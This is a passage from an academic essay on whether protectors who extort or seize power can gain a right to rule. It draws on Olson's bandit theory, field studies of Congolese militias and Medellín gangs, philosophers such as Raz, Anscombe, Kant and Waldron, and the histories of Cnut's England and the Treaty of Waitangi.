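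The bandit still takes as much as he can, raising the tax until a further increase would discourage so much work that his revenue would fall. His tax rate also determines how much he spends on public goods such as roads and courts. If he takes a share *t* of all income *Y* and spends *G* on public goods, he is left with *tY* − *G*. An extra unit of spending pays him only if it raises income by at least 1/*t*. In Olson's example he takes a third, so he spends until the last unit raises income by 3. At a tax of 50 per cent, he spends until the last unit raises income by 2.

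Suppose an irrigation ditch would cost 100 and raise the harvest by 180. A ruler who takes half the harvest would collect 90 of the increase and lose 10 overall, so he doesn't dig the ditch, even though the farmers would have kept the other 90. The ruler and the farmers as a group would gain from any spending that yields more than it costs.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a self-interested majority that earns its living in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat would, because when high taxes discourage work, it loses earnings as well as tax revenue. If its share of market income is large enough, it takes nothing from the minority. The same reasoning applies to public goods. If the people in charge received half of any extra income as tax and another 30 per cent as their own earnings, they would keep spending until the last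 unit spent added only 1.25 units of income, and they would dig the ditch.

Olson's theory explains how subjects could gain from a ruler who cares nothing for them. But Olson compares their lives under a stationary bandit with life among roving bandits, and the stationary bandit used to be one of those, so part of what they gain is that he has stopped raiding. He also has no such interest in the prosperity of people outside his border. Olson thought that most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who collects half the income of every province he conquers has a motive both to protect his subjects from thieves and to start wars with his neighbours.

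### Armed groups and mineral prices in eastern Congo

During the wars of the late 1990s, the Congolese government lost control of much of the east, and dozens of armed groups took over villages and mines there. Some came to look much like governments. By September 2017, a group called the Nduma Defence of Congo-Renouvelé controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village, handed out tax tokens, punished theft and sexual offences, and had its own anthem.

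Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used changes in mineral prices to find out when such groups settle down. His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, working with local elders and interviewing randomly chosen households in private. For each year from 1995 to 2013, they reconstructed which armed groups were in those villages and at 411 nearby mining sites, and what the groups did there.

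The study's design relies on a physical difference between gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. Coltan is bulky. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, which an armed man on the path can see and tax. A day's gold weighs a few grams, and miners hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. In 2000, manufacturers expecting a surge in demand for Sony's new PlayStation 2 rushed to buy coltan, and its price rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe asset. Neither price rise had much to do with what Congolese militias were doing, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare places with and without each mineral as its price changed. He used American prices because villagers' memories of local prices were unreliable.

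When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of mines, mainly those near airstrips from which traders could fly the ore out. They provided security there and taxed the loads leaving the mines. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect the money. These results fit Olson's theory well, since the groups settled wherever they could take a regular share.

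The price rise also brought violence. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with about 25 in gold areas. So many people near the coltan mines gained a protector because their land had become worth fighting over, and in some places the protector was presumably the group that had just attacked them.

Sánchez de la Sierra tested whether villagers gained by asking about events that people remember well. He counted the cattle that households acquired, the weddings in the village (which are expensive because the groom's family pays a bride price) and the migrants who chose to move there, and combined these counts into a welfare index. He divided the armed groups into three types: militias, Congolese army units running their own illegal rackets, and "external" groups that represented the interests of foreign ethnic groups.

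Having a stationary bandit from a militia was associated with an index 0.24 standard deviations higher than having none, and having one from the army with an index 0.32 higher. Villages under external groups did no better than villages with no stationary bandit. But armed groups may have picked villages that were getting richer, so he also used a 2003 peace agreement, under which many groups withdrew, to compare the villages they left with villages that no group had held. By this method, a militia raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, while the main external group had no clear effect. The method assumes that the agreement affected these villages differently only because the armed groups left, which is hard to verify in a country coming out of a war.

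The index is also limited to households that had settled in a village before 2000 and still had someone there to interview more than a decade later, so it leaves out the losses of families whom an armed group had killed or driven out for good.

The surveyors asked households whether they had regarded each group that controlled their village as legitimate. Households said they had in 75 per cent of episodes involving a village militia, whose members were mostly local men, and in 69 per cent of those involving the army. The figure was only 20 per cent for the larger regional militias and 17 per cent for external groups. Yet the gains under militia rule came from the regional militias. Village militias had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. Many villagers thus seem not to have regarded regional militias as legitimate, even though rule by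 these militias made villages like theirs better off.

These gains can also disappear quickly. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a follow-up study by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, examines a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing villages. The rebels turned to plundering the people they had been taxing. An earlier version of this work, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concludes that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if they expect to go on taxing for a long time. Olson's theory predicts this too, since a bandit who expects to lose his territory soon has no reason to spare it.

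A militia could cite this finding as a reason to leave it in place, and could truthfully warn that villagers will suffer if the army cuts off its tax revenue. The army ought to take that warning seriously when it plans an operation. But the militia itself would commit the crimes it warns about, so its restraint so far is not a service that earns it the right to rule.

### Medellín's combos

The state is present in Medellín, a city of 2.6 million people with a professional civil service and about as many police officers per resident as Los Angeles. Yet nearly every poor or middle-income neighbourhood also has a combo, a small gang that typically has 15 to 40 salaried members and controls a few blocks. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) counted about 350 combos in the city. They interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, many of them in prison, and in 2019 they surveyed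 nearly 7,000 residents and business owners.

Combos make most of their money by selling drugs. Most also charge some residents and businesses a weekly security fee, which locals call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median fee was about one dollar for a household and two for a business, or roughly 3 per cent of the business's profits. Municipal taxes took about 6 per cent. While 89 per cent of businesses disapproved of the vacuna, only 27 per cent thought it was too high, compared with 54 per cent who thought their taxes were too high. About half of the respondents expected the combo to threaten or assault people who refused to pay. The rest thought it would only stop protecting them.

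In return, combos chase thieves, break up fights, collect debts and settle quarrels between neighbours. Blattman and colleagues asked how often the combo and the state stepped in on 17 common problems, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34, but the combo scored higher in 31 per cent of neighbourhoods. Combos stepped in much more often than the state over large unpaid debts (0.39 against 0.22) and much less often over noise (0.19 against 0.43). Residents also found combos easier to reach, since they are always there, while city offices close in the evenings and on Colombia's many public holidays.

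The combo's justice is rough. One community leader described fines of 100,000 to 500,000 pesos for fighting, whoever had started it. Some combos openly side with whoever hires them or has friends in the gang, and residents have few ways to hold them to account. Residents rated the state as fairer than the combo (0.55 against 0.41) and trusted it more (0.57 against 0.36). Still, only 46 per cent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo, and some of the others feared what might replace it.

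When Blattman and colleagues asked combo leaders why they kept order, several said they did it mainly to protect their drug sales, not to collect fees. Police have no reason to visit a quiet street, and grateful neighbours don't inform. These answers count against the view, usual among economists, that gangs govern where the state does not and that more policing should therefore drive them out of governing.

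The researchers tested this using a change to the city's internal borders. In 1987 the city council redrew six large districts into 16 smaller ones, and each block began getting its police and dispute-resolution services from offices in its new district. Two blocks on opposite sides of a new border could be almost next door to each other, yet one now depended on a more distant office. Over the next three decades the city nearly tripled its police per resident, so the block nearer its office was also nearer to the added police. The researchers paired blocks within 300 metres of a new border and compared what people on each side reported in 2019. The distance to their respective offices typically differed by about 400 metres.

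Residents of the nearer blocks reported about 24 per cent more governing by the combo and about 11 per cent more by the state, though the state difference could be due to chance. The combos responded most strongly where they could expect large drug profits, and hardly at all where they could expect little. When the researchers paired blocks across invented borders, the effect disappeared. They had no block-level records of gangs from before 1987, so they had to assume that the council had not drawn its borders around gang territories.

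The evidence did not support the leaders' claim about gratitude. In areas near profitable drug markets, residents of blocks closer to the state saw the combo govern more but regarded it as less legitimate, and they also thought less of the state. The researchers consider it more plausible that combos keep order so that the police stay away, but without data on police visits they could not test this directly.

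Olson's bandit wants his subjects to prosper because he lives off their income. A combo lives mainly off its drug customers, many of whom come from elsewhere, and needs only quiet from the neighbours. That may be why its fees are low, but it also makes its protection precarious. Blattman and colleagues point out that gangs in El Salvador, where there is hardly any retail drug trade, have provided little order and extorted far more. They warn that if Medellín legalised drugs or treated more addicts, its combos might become more abusive too. A resident's safety would then depend on whether her protectors still found it useful, much as the slave in Pettit's argument depends on the goodwill of a kind master.

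### What to compare the protection with

All of these estimates of benefit depend on the baseline, and changing it can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a gang threatens to do 100 units of harm to a street unless the residents pay it 30. They pay, and nobody harms them. The residents are 70 units better off than if the gang had carried out its threat, but 30 units worse off than if it had left them alone.

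| What would happen otherwise | Harm avoided | Fee | Residents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang carries out its threat | 100 | 30 | +70 |
| There is no gang, and nobody else attacks | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| There is no gang, but rivals attack | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| There are rivals, but the gang never fought them | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The last line assumes that 50 of the 60 units of harm from the rivals exist only because the gang has been fighting them. If the gang had left its rivals alone, they would have done 10 units of harm, which the residents are paying 30 to avoid.

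The gang's own threat cannot be the right baseline. If it threatened 200 instead of 100, the residents' "gain" from paying would rise from 70 to 170, so the gang could become a greater benefactor by making worse threats. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) discusses a similar case, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every day offers one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines give different answers, we should use the one the slave himself would prefer. Since no slave would prefer the beatings, the owner's proposal counts as a threat.

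Choosing between 60 and 10 is harder because each figure is right for a different purpose. If the residents are deciding whether to ask the police to arrest the whole gang tonight, they should use 60, because the rivals are already armed and angry and will come whether or not the gang should have provoked them. The residents might reasonably let the gang stay until the police can guard the street. When the gang demands gratitude, payment or obedience for keeping the rivals out, the residents should use 10, because the gang already owed them protection from the other 50, just as the boatman who pushed the swimmer in already owed him a rescue. At most, the gang can ask for a fee for dealing with the 10 it had no part in causing.

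Even this rule needs a judgement about who was in the wrong. If the rivals came to rob the street, the gang drove them off, and the rivals returned in greater numbers for revenge, the extra danger exists only because the gang fought them. But if the gang was right to fight, it would be unfair to blame it for that danger. The baseline should leave out only the dangers that a protector created wrongfully, or at least without a good enough reason. Someone has to decide which dangers those are, and the protector is badly placed to do so.

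The gang might also say that if it had not fought the rivals, some other gang would have. This is a form of the replaceability argument, that a dangerous act adds little danger if others would have done it anyway. If that is true, the residents may have lost less through this gang than the last line suggests. But it does not support the gang's claim to a fee, just as a thief who takes a purse still has to give it back even if another thief was about to take it.

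Neither field study can supply the figure in the last line. The villages in eastern Congo without a stationary bandit were still in a region at war, and the armed groups elsewhere in the sample were among those fighting it. Comparing villages with and without a stationary bandit shows roughly what a village gained from having a militia while other armed men were around, which corresponds to the 60. It doesn't show what the village would have been like if the militias had never fought. The people in Medellín who feared a gap if their combo left were probably also thinking of the 60.

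Totals also don't show who loses. A combo might bring a street a net gain of 30 because the grocer gains 50 and a man it beat up and expelled on a false accusation loses 20. Williams's basic legitimation demand requires the ruler to have an explanation for each subject, and the grocer's gain would not serve as an explanation for the expelled man.

### Whether the benefit gives a right to rule

Suppose a protector passes the strictest of these comparisons, so that people are better off under him even when we leave out every danger he wrongly created. Simmons would reply that a benefit nobody asked for gives him no authority. Two influential philosophers disagree with Simmons in different ways, and their views are more favourable to a well-behaved gang than one might expect.

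The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out what he called the service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. The normal way to show that someone has authority over me is to show that I would act better on my own reasons by treating his directives as binding than by relying on my own judgement. His directives should rest on those reasons, and when a directive binds me, I act on it instead of weighing the reasons again. Raz later added that the matter must be one where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself.

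Two neighbours in Medellín might quarrel for a year about a wall, each with good reason to want a fair settlement but too angry to propose one. If the combo's leader usually settles such disputes sensibly, they may do better by accepting his decision than by continuing to argue. On Raz's account, he could then have authority over them about walls, but this would not give him authority about anything else. Such authority also varies with the person, so a builder who knows more about walls than he does might not be bound by his ruling.

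However, a protector can itself create the reasons for obeying it. If the combo starts shooting at its rivals at eight every evening, residents who unquestioningly obey its order to be indoors by eight will live longer than those who judge for themselves. A defender of Raz could answer that residents also have reasons to stop the shooting, and that a habit of obeying the gang would make them worse at acting on those reasons. This is plausible if residents have some means of resisting, but otherwise the gang's orders may pass the test precisely because the gang has made the evenings so dangerous.

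Stephen Darwall made a more general objection in *Authority and Reasons* (2010). Even if I would do better by following someone's directives, that alone doesn't give him standing to demand that I do, or to hold me to account if I don't. I might eat much better if I obeyed my neighbour, a dietician, but I wouldn't wrong her by having a second slice of cake. Likewise, the two neighbours may be foolish to ignore the combo's decision about their wall, but it is hard to see how they would wrong the combo by doing so.

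The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed the comparison between governments and criminals in "On the Source of the Authority of the State" (1978). Christmas's *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity* opens with Anscombe's remark that in a place the Mafia ran smoothly, she might feel "as safe and unimpeded and unthreatened as people do under many governments". A feeling of safety therefore cannot distinguish a government from a gang, so Anscombe looked for another difference between them.

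Anscombe derived authority from necessary tasks. Children cannot bring themselves up, so someone has to do it, and whoever has that task has a right to what it requires, including a degree of obedience. Protecting people from violence is also a necessary task. According to the summary in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, Anscombe held that private people may use force to repel an attack but may not later pursue and punish the attacker. Punishment requires an established procedure for trying and convicting people, which only a government can provide. As *Anscombe's philosophy of law* presents her view, particular rights exist within the practice of law, and the state's task of protecting the people in its society justifies the practice as a whole.

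On this view, a body's authority depends much more on the task it carries out, and how, than on its name or pedigree. It seems to follow that a crime syndicate could become a civil authority if it took on protecting everyone in its territory and tried people by regular procedures before punishing them. A state that gave up protecting people and merely took their money would have lapsed into banditry, even if its officials kept their uniforms. Medellín's combos fall well short of this standard, since they fine both parties to a fight and favour the people who hire them. The Congolese group with the census and the penal code might come closer, depending on how it tried people.

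Anscombe's view also explains better than Raz's what is wrong with a pure racketeer. A task that exists only because the gang keeps threatening people isn't a necessary part of human life. But where people also face real outside dangers, a gang that has made those dangers worse may still be carrying out a task that someone has to do.

A group does not gain a right to protect people merely because someone has to do it, or because the group does it well. If two militias and the villagers' own guards could each keep raiders out of a village, the village's need for protection gives none of them a better claim than the others. A militia might reply that only it is strong enough, and in an emergency people may have a duty not to hinder it. That reply is much weaker if the militia is the only candidate because it disarmed everyone else.

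Anscombe's example of bringing up children makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a man kidnaps a small girl and then looks after her well. She needs care, he is the only adult in the house, and he has to feed her tonight. She would be wise to listen when he tells her not to touch the stove. He still has no right to bring her up, and certainly no right to keep out the people who have come to take her home.

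## Cnut's England, the Crown in New Zealand, and rule that began in wrong

The kidnapper cannot justify keeping the girl from the people at the door, because they have a better claim to her than he does. Many rulers who seized power by force, however, kept it for so long that nobody with a better claim remained. Hardly any government would have authority if a wrongful beginning disqualified a ruler forever. But if time can remove the disqualification, a racketeer may gain authority just by staying in power long enough.

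Time may do more to legitimize a ruler whose rule began with a wrong if neither the people he wronged nor their heirs are still making claims. In eleventh-century England, raiders who had lived by extortion took over the government, and all their victims died long ago. In New Zealand, the British Crown promised Māori its protection in 1840 but made war on some of them in the 1860s, and their descendants still dispute its authority.

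### How Viking tribute became a royal tax

An Old English poem describes the battle of Maldon, which an English army fought against Viking raiders in 991. Before the fighting, a messenger tells the English commander, Byrhtnoth, that the raiders will sail away and keep the peace if he pays the gold they ask and accepts their protection. Byrhtnoth refused and died in the battle. King Æthelred then paid the raiders 10,000 pounds.

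Cohen (2018), in *Danegeld*, traces how such payments turned into a tax. At first the English paid *gafol*, or tribute, to make an army stop raiding. From 1012 they also owed *heregeld*, or "army tax", which paid a Scandinavian fleet to stay and fight for the English king. People now often call both of them Danegeld, although Yorke, in *Danegeld*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that Norman officials used that name for the army tax. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, a set of annals that survives in several manuscripts, records these sums:

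| Year | Pounds paid | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 991 | 10,000 | |
| 994 | 16,000 | 22,000 in the peace treaty |
| 1002 | 24,000 | |
| 1007 | 36,000 | 30,000 in manuscript E |
| 1009 | 3,000 (east Kent only) | |
| 1012 | 48,000 | 8,000 in manuscript E |
| 1014 | 21,000 (army tax) | |
| 1018 | 82,500 | 83,000 in manuscript E |

The main figures add up to 240,500 pounds, or 195,000 with manuscript E's figures for 1007, 1012 and 1018. The annalist behind these entries was probably writing between 1016 and 1023, long after the earliest payments. The historian John Gillingham rejected the larger sums because he thought England could not have afforded them, while M. K. Lawson and D. M. Metcalf defended them. Cohen notes that England could have afforded the payments by most estimates of the size of its economy, that the mints struck enough coin, and that churches and nobles held silver that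 could have covered a shortfall.

Later taxes give some reason to doubt the reported size of the 1018 levy. In 1041, Worcester revolted against a king who had suddenly quadrupled the army tax to raise about 21,000 pounds, and he put the revolt down with extreme violence. Cohen thinks Edward the Confessor, who came to the throne the next year, could never raise much more than 11,000 pounds. The levy of 1018 would have been more than seven times that amount. The exact sums are uncertain, but the payments were clearly heavy, and from 1002 at the latest they seem to have fallen on the whole country.

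Paying did not make the English safe for long. According to the annals in dot-domesday's *The Vikings Return*, the king's councillors decided on the payment of 1007 although it was "hateful to them all", and two years later another army arrived. Æthelred also helped to provoke attacks. In November 1002 he ordered the killing of the Danes in England because he had heard they were plotting to murder him, and the Danish king Swein invaded the following year. Æthelred could not rely on the Vikings he hired either. A Danish nobleman named Pallig took his gold, silver and estates, and then joined a raiding fleet in Devon. The army tax of 1012 was meant to pay for the ships of Thorkell the Tall, who had until then been leading the army ravaging the country.

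Swein conquered England in 1013 and died a few weeks later. Æthelred then drove out Swein's son Cnut, who put ashore at Sandwich the hostages the English had given his father. According to dot-domesday, Cnut had their hands, ears and noses cut off. He returned with a new army in 1015 and fought Æthelred's son Edmund until the two agreed to divide the kingdom. Edmund died in November 1016, and Cnut took the rest of the kingdom.

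Cnut called the chief men of England to London. According to a Worcester chronicler whose account appears in dot-domesday's *Danish England*, they swore to choose him as king, to obey him and to raise taxes for his army, and they renounced Edmund's brothers and sons. The chronicler adds that some of them lied about Edmund's wishes in hope of a reward, and that Cnut soon had several of these men killed. Cnut's army had just beaten theirs, so their oath is no better evidence of free consent than the signatures on the Engagement.

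In 1018 Cnut collected 72,000 pounds from the country and another 10,500 from London. Part of his army then went home to Denmark, and he kept 40 ships. At a meeting in Oxford that year, Danes and English agreed to live under the laws of Æthelred's father, Edgar. Archbishop Wulfstan of York seems to have drafted the resulting code, in which the king's councillors also promised to love Cnut with due loyalty. In a later code, Cnut told his officials to supply his household from his own estates and not to take provisions from people against their will.

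Cnut and his sons kept levying the army tax to pay for the fleet, probably every year. Cohen finds signs that a landholder who failed to pay could lose his land, and that a richer neighbour could get it cheaply by paying the overdue tax.

In 1019 Cnut sailed to Denmark, probably to secure the Danish throne after his brother's death. In a letter to the English from 1019 or 1020, he said that he had spent his own money to end the hostility that threatened them. He said that when he heard of a greater danger, he had gone himself to Denmark, the country from which they had suffered most. He promised that no enemy would reach them from there as long as he lived and they supported him properly. He did not mention that he and his father had led the armies that did much of the harm, or that much of his money had presumably come from the English. In the same letter he ordered Thorkell, now an earl,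 to correct anyone who defied God's law or the king's authority. If Thorkell could not, he and Cnut would together destroy the offender or drive him out of the country.

### What time did for Cnut

The German bishop Thietmar of Merseburg heard in 1018 that Cnut had destroyed the crews of thirty pirate ships. He remarked that Cnut, who had invaded and ravaged England with his father, was now its only defender. Cnut evidently did protect England, since the Chronicle records no Viking attack on it in the rest of his reign.

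Most of the levy of 1018 seems to have paid off Cnut's own army, and people owe nothing for relief from a danger that their protector controls. But the 40 ships also kept away fleets that Cnut had never commanded. Vikings had been raiding England since before he was born, so part of the army tax may have bought safety from a danger he had not created. Edward the Confessor dismissed the last of the hired ships in 1050 and abolished the tax a year later, which suggests that by then he thought he no longer needed the ships.

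Even an honest benefit doesn't give a ruler authority if Simmons is right about unsolicited favours. Hume believed that almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation, but that its rulers could gain authority over time. People at first obey a new ruler out of fear, but as they get used to his family they come to regard it as their lawful line. Hume considered this a real title because people would never agree on whom to obey if they had to trace every ruler's claim back to an innocent beginning. Long possession of power is a test that almost anyone can apply.

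That is a good reason not to start a civil war over events in one's great-grandfather's time. It is a less persuasive account of the ruler's own rights, because it favours whoever is best at holding on to power. It also helps Cnut less than one might expect, because Æthelred's sons were alive in Normandy throughout his nineteen-year reign. One of them, Edward the Confessor, became king seven years after Cnut's death.

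In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that subjects must obey the established ruler, however he gained power and however long he has held it. Historians may investigate the origin of that power freely, but subjects ought not to inquire into it with a view to acting on what they find. People must also obey a government established by a successful revolution, though success does not make an unlawful revolution right. Kant worries that people who resist their ruler because of his origins destroy the only authority that can settle disputes between them, and so return everyone to a condition without law.

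Kant's argument protects a ruler only where there is a common law to preserve. It would not have applied to Cnut when he had hostages mutilated at Sandwich, but it would have applied a few years later, when he was governing through English courts. By then, on Kant's view, a hostage's widow would have had to obey the man who had ordered the mutilation, though she could still say publicly that he had done wrong.

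Copp (1999), in *The Idea of a Legitimate State*, tests such views on an invented case. A drug-smuggling cartel overthrows the elected government of a country called Exemplar and sets up a dictatorship with a new constitution. Other governments eventually recognise it. Copp says that neither the coup nor the recognition gives the cartel a right to rule, because it had no such right when it was a band of criminals and nothing since has changed its moral position.

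Yet Copp concludes that the cartel's state can become legitimate, perhaps quite soon. Every society needs to survive, to avoid tearing itself apart and to live in peace with its neighbours, and he thinks societies today can meet these needs better with a state than without one. He derives from this a presumption that existing states are legitimate and can create duties by passing laws that are not unjust. The presumption does not cover the cartel's state while Exemplar's old state survives underground as a workable alternative. Once the old state is gone, only the cartel's state can serve the society's needs.

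Copp compares the citizens to passengers at sea in a leaky boat, with no other boat to move to. The passengers have strong reasons to follow the captain's orders, although they might be justified in a mutiny if he is incompetent and unjust.

This conclusion seems to reward the cartel for hunting down the last ministers of the old government, since doing so removes the obstacle to its own legitimacy. Copp could reply that the duty to obey exists for society's sake, not to reward the cartel, whose leaders still deserve punishment for the coup. That reply seems fair, but it limits what the leaders gain. People who have reason to obey the cartel while it is the only government keep the right to build another, and if the cartel destroys their attempts, it cannot defend its rule by pointing out that there is no alternative.

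Unlike the cartel, Cnut took over a working state instead of replacing it. Copp defines a state as the institutions that run a legal system and the people who hold office in them. Cnut promised to keep Edgar's laws and ruled through many of the same offices. A farmer in 1020 might have owed obedience to his local court for the same reasons as in 990, whoever was king. Anscombe's view is that a crime syndicate could become an authority by taking on a government's work, so for her too the courts would matter more than how Cnut came to power. But respect for the courts does not explain why the man who had attacked the country should be their head.

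### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Māori had lived in New Zealand for centuries before Europeans arrived, in many independent tribes made up of smaller kin groups, with no common government. By 1840 about 2,000 Europeans had settled among them. Most were British, and they included missionaries, traders, whalers, runaway sailors and escaped convicts. No British court in the country could try them. Traders had sold muskets to the tribes, which made wars between tribes far deadlier. In 1831 thirteen northern chiefs wrote to King William IV, asking him to be their protector and to restrain any of his people who made trouble.

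Britain had therefore helped create the danger. In the English text of the treaty that followed, the Crown's reasons for acting include the number of its subjects already in New Zealand, the rapid growth of emigration, and the harm that would result from the lack of laws. The Crown had not sent the whalers or the convicts to New Zealand, so the danger was a by-product of British expansion and not a threat designed to win the chiefs' submission. But only the Crown had a claim to the newcomers' obedience. If it had a duty to control them, it could not fairly demand anything from Māori in return, least of all their independence.

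Captain William Hobson presented the treaty to northern chiefs at Waitangi in February 1840, on behalf of Queen Victoria. The missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated it overnight. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed copies around the country, and all but about 40 of them signed the Māori text, which differs from the English one:

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| First article | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | The chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or government, a word formed from "governor" |
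| Second article | The Crown guarantees possession of lands, forests and fisheries, and has the first right to buy land | The Crown guarantees *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over lands, villages and treasures, and may buy land that owners wish to sell |
| Third article | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

Under the English text, a chief gave up his right to rule and kept his property, while under the Māori text he accepted a governor and kept his authority over his own people. Many signers knew of governors from missionary teaching or visits to Sydney, but had little reason to think a governor would replace them.

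Historians still disagree about whether the translators meant to hide the transfer of sovereignty, but their intent may not matter much to whether the chiefs consented. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that Europeans need a contract to settle on land that herding and hunting peoples depend on, and that the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. He also rejects the excuse that taking land by force does the world good in the end. By that standard, the Crown could claim from the chiefs only what someone had explained to them. Kant's warning against questioning the origins of a ruler's power does not support the Crown's claim under the English text, since in 1840 the chiefs were not yet anyone's subjects.

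### War, confiscation and the 1995 settlement

By the end of the 1850s, settlers outnumbered Māori and wanted more land. In 1858 a group of tribes chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero of Waikato, partly to stop land sales. In July 1863 the governor, George Grey, sent troops across the Mangatāwhiri stream, the boundary of the king's territory, and claimed that Waikato was planning to attack Auckland. After defeating the king's forces, the colonial government confiscated about 1.2 million acres of Waikato land under an Act that treated its owners as rebels.

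With the invasion, the Crown became the danger. Even if Grey sincerely feared an attack on Auckland, such an attack would have justified defending the town, not taking farms from families who had fled south. By calling Waikato people rebels, the Crown also assumed that they owed it obedience, which was in dispute. Williams's Spartans openly treated the Helots as enemies, but the Crown claimed that this duty to obey made it wrong for Waikato people to fight back. If the chiefs had never given up their authority, the Waikato people were defending their country against an invasion.

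Waikato sought the return of its land for well over a century. A royal commission in the 1920s called the confiscation excessive, and from the 1940s the Crown paid the tribe a small annual sum. But Waikato held to the principle that because the Crown had taken land, it should return land. In May 1995 the tribe and the government signed a settlement worth 170 million New Zealand dollars, which included land equal to roughly 3 per cent of the area confiscated.

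The Act that gave effect to the settlement contains an apology, in which the Crown admits that it acted unjustly in sending its forces across the stream and in "unfairly labelling Waikato as rebels". The Crown also acknowledges that the confiscated land helped make New Zealand wealthy while Waikato lost the benefit of it. Queen Elizabeth II signed the Act in person that November.

Waikato-Tainui, as the tribal confederation is now known, agreed not to reopen the confiscation claim but left some other claims, including one to the Waikato River, for later. It also protected itself against settling too early. If the total value of all treaty settlements passed one billion dollars in 1994 money, the Crown would have to make further payments to keep Waikato's share at 17 per cent. The total passed that mark, and the Crown has made several such payments.

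### The dispute over sovereignty since 2014

The 1995 settlement dealt with the confiscation but left open whether Māori had ever given the Crown authority over them. That question was taken up by the Waitangi Tribunal, which Parliament set up in 1975 to investigate Māori claims that the Crown had broken the treaty. Most of its recommendations do not bind the government. In *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014), a report on claims from the north, the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not cede their sovereignty, meaning the power to make and enforce law over their people and territories, and that they agreed to share power with a governor who would keep the peace by controlling British subjects.

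Christopher Finlayson, the minister then in charge of treaty settlements, replied that the Crown undoubtedly had sovereignty. He was partly answering a different question from the Tribunal, which examined what the chiefs had agreed to in 1840, not how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises now. New Zealand's courts treat Parliament as the supreme lawmaker and do not examine the basis of that authority. If the Tribunal is right, the basis of the Crown's authority over the north is much closer to Hume's long possession than to a treaty.

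The dispute has since sharpened. In 2024 David Seymour, the leader of the small ACT party, introduced a bill to define the treaty's principles in law, beginning with the government's full power to govern. Tens of thousands marched to Parliament to oppose it, and in April 2025 Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11. Paul Goldsmith, the current minister for treaty settlements, has objected to a clause in a draft settlement with the tribe Te Whānau-ā-Apanui, under which the two sides would have agreed to disagree about sovereignty. As of 2026, the Tribunal's finding still has no legal force, and Ngāpuhi, the large northern tribe whose chiefs were among the first to sign the treaty, has not settled its claims.

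### Whether circumstances can supersede a wrong

The New Zealand philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that a change of circumstances can make an arrangement just even if it came about unjustly. He calls this supersession. He imagines two groups in a desert, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way to the other's waterhole and drinks there, which is unjust because the intruders have enough water of their own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the invaded one. The intruders are now entitled to share it, although they were wrong to come.

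In New Zealand, millions of people who had no part in the confiscations now depend on the land. Waldron adds that property matters largely because people build their lives around it, and that after several generations the descendants of the dispossessed no longer build their daily lives around the lost land, while other people do. Critics reply that this overlooks the way many Māori understand their tie to a place, and Waldron has accepted that his account of such ties was underdeveloped.

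He extends the argument to sovereignty. A modern state has to do many things that nobody expected of a government in 1840, and he doubts that justice requires handing sovereignty back to groups that could not do them. He does not think this lack of capacity would have justified the original takeover, which makes it harder to see why it should count so heavily now. The Crown is also being judged by a standard it set itself if settlers shaped what people expected of a government through institutions that largely excluded Māori.

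The intruders in the waterhole example did not cause the drought, so the example does not cover protectors who create the danger. If the intruders had poisoned the other waterholes, their children would still need to drink, and it would be cruel to drive them away. But the adults who poisoned the water could not use the shortage to justify controlling the last waterhole. The Crown's government promoted much of the immigration that later made it impractical to return the land. The difficulty of returning it gives today's householders in Hamilton, a city on confiscated land, a good reason to keep their homes, but it is a much weaker justification for the Crown's authority over Waikato.

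Some critics worry that Waldron's thesis encourages wrongdoers to take what they want and hold on until circumstances change. He answers that we should not deny a true principle because someone might exploit it. That is fair, but we can still make the exploitation less profitable by insisting on payment for the wrong.

Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that reparation remains due even when the thing taken need not be returned. He imagines three groups of explorers stranded on a planet, each with enough resources to flourish. One group wrongly takes part of another's supply, and generations later a disaster destroys the takers' original supply. Their descendants would now die without what was taken, so restitution, the return of the thing itself, would be wrong. But Harrison thinks that reparation, which may take the form of money or an apology, is still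 due. Because it must come from the wrongdoer, the takers would still owe the victims something even if the third group made up their losses.

Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, accepts this distinction but thinks Harrison gives it the wrong basis. Harrison bases reparation on injury, which writers usually measure by how much better off the victim would have been without the wrong. This measure is hard to apply when the original victims are dead. Without the war of 1863, different couples would have had different children, so a Waikato woman born in 1990 would probably never have existed. It is odd to say that the war made her worse off. Lambrecht proposes that a claim to redress arises from being wronged, whether or not one is injured. A person who secretly reads your phone wrongs you even if you never find out and come to no harm.

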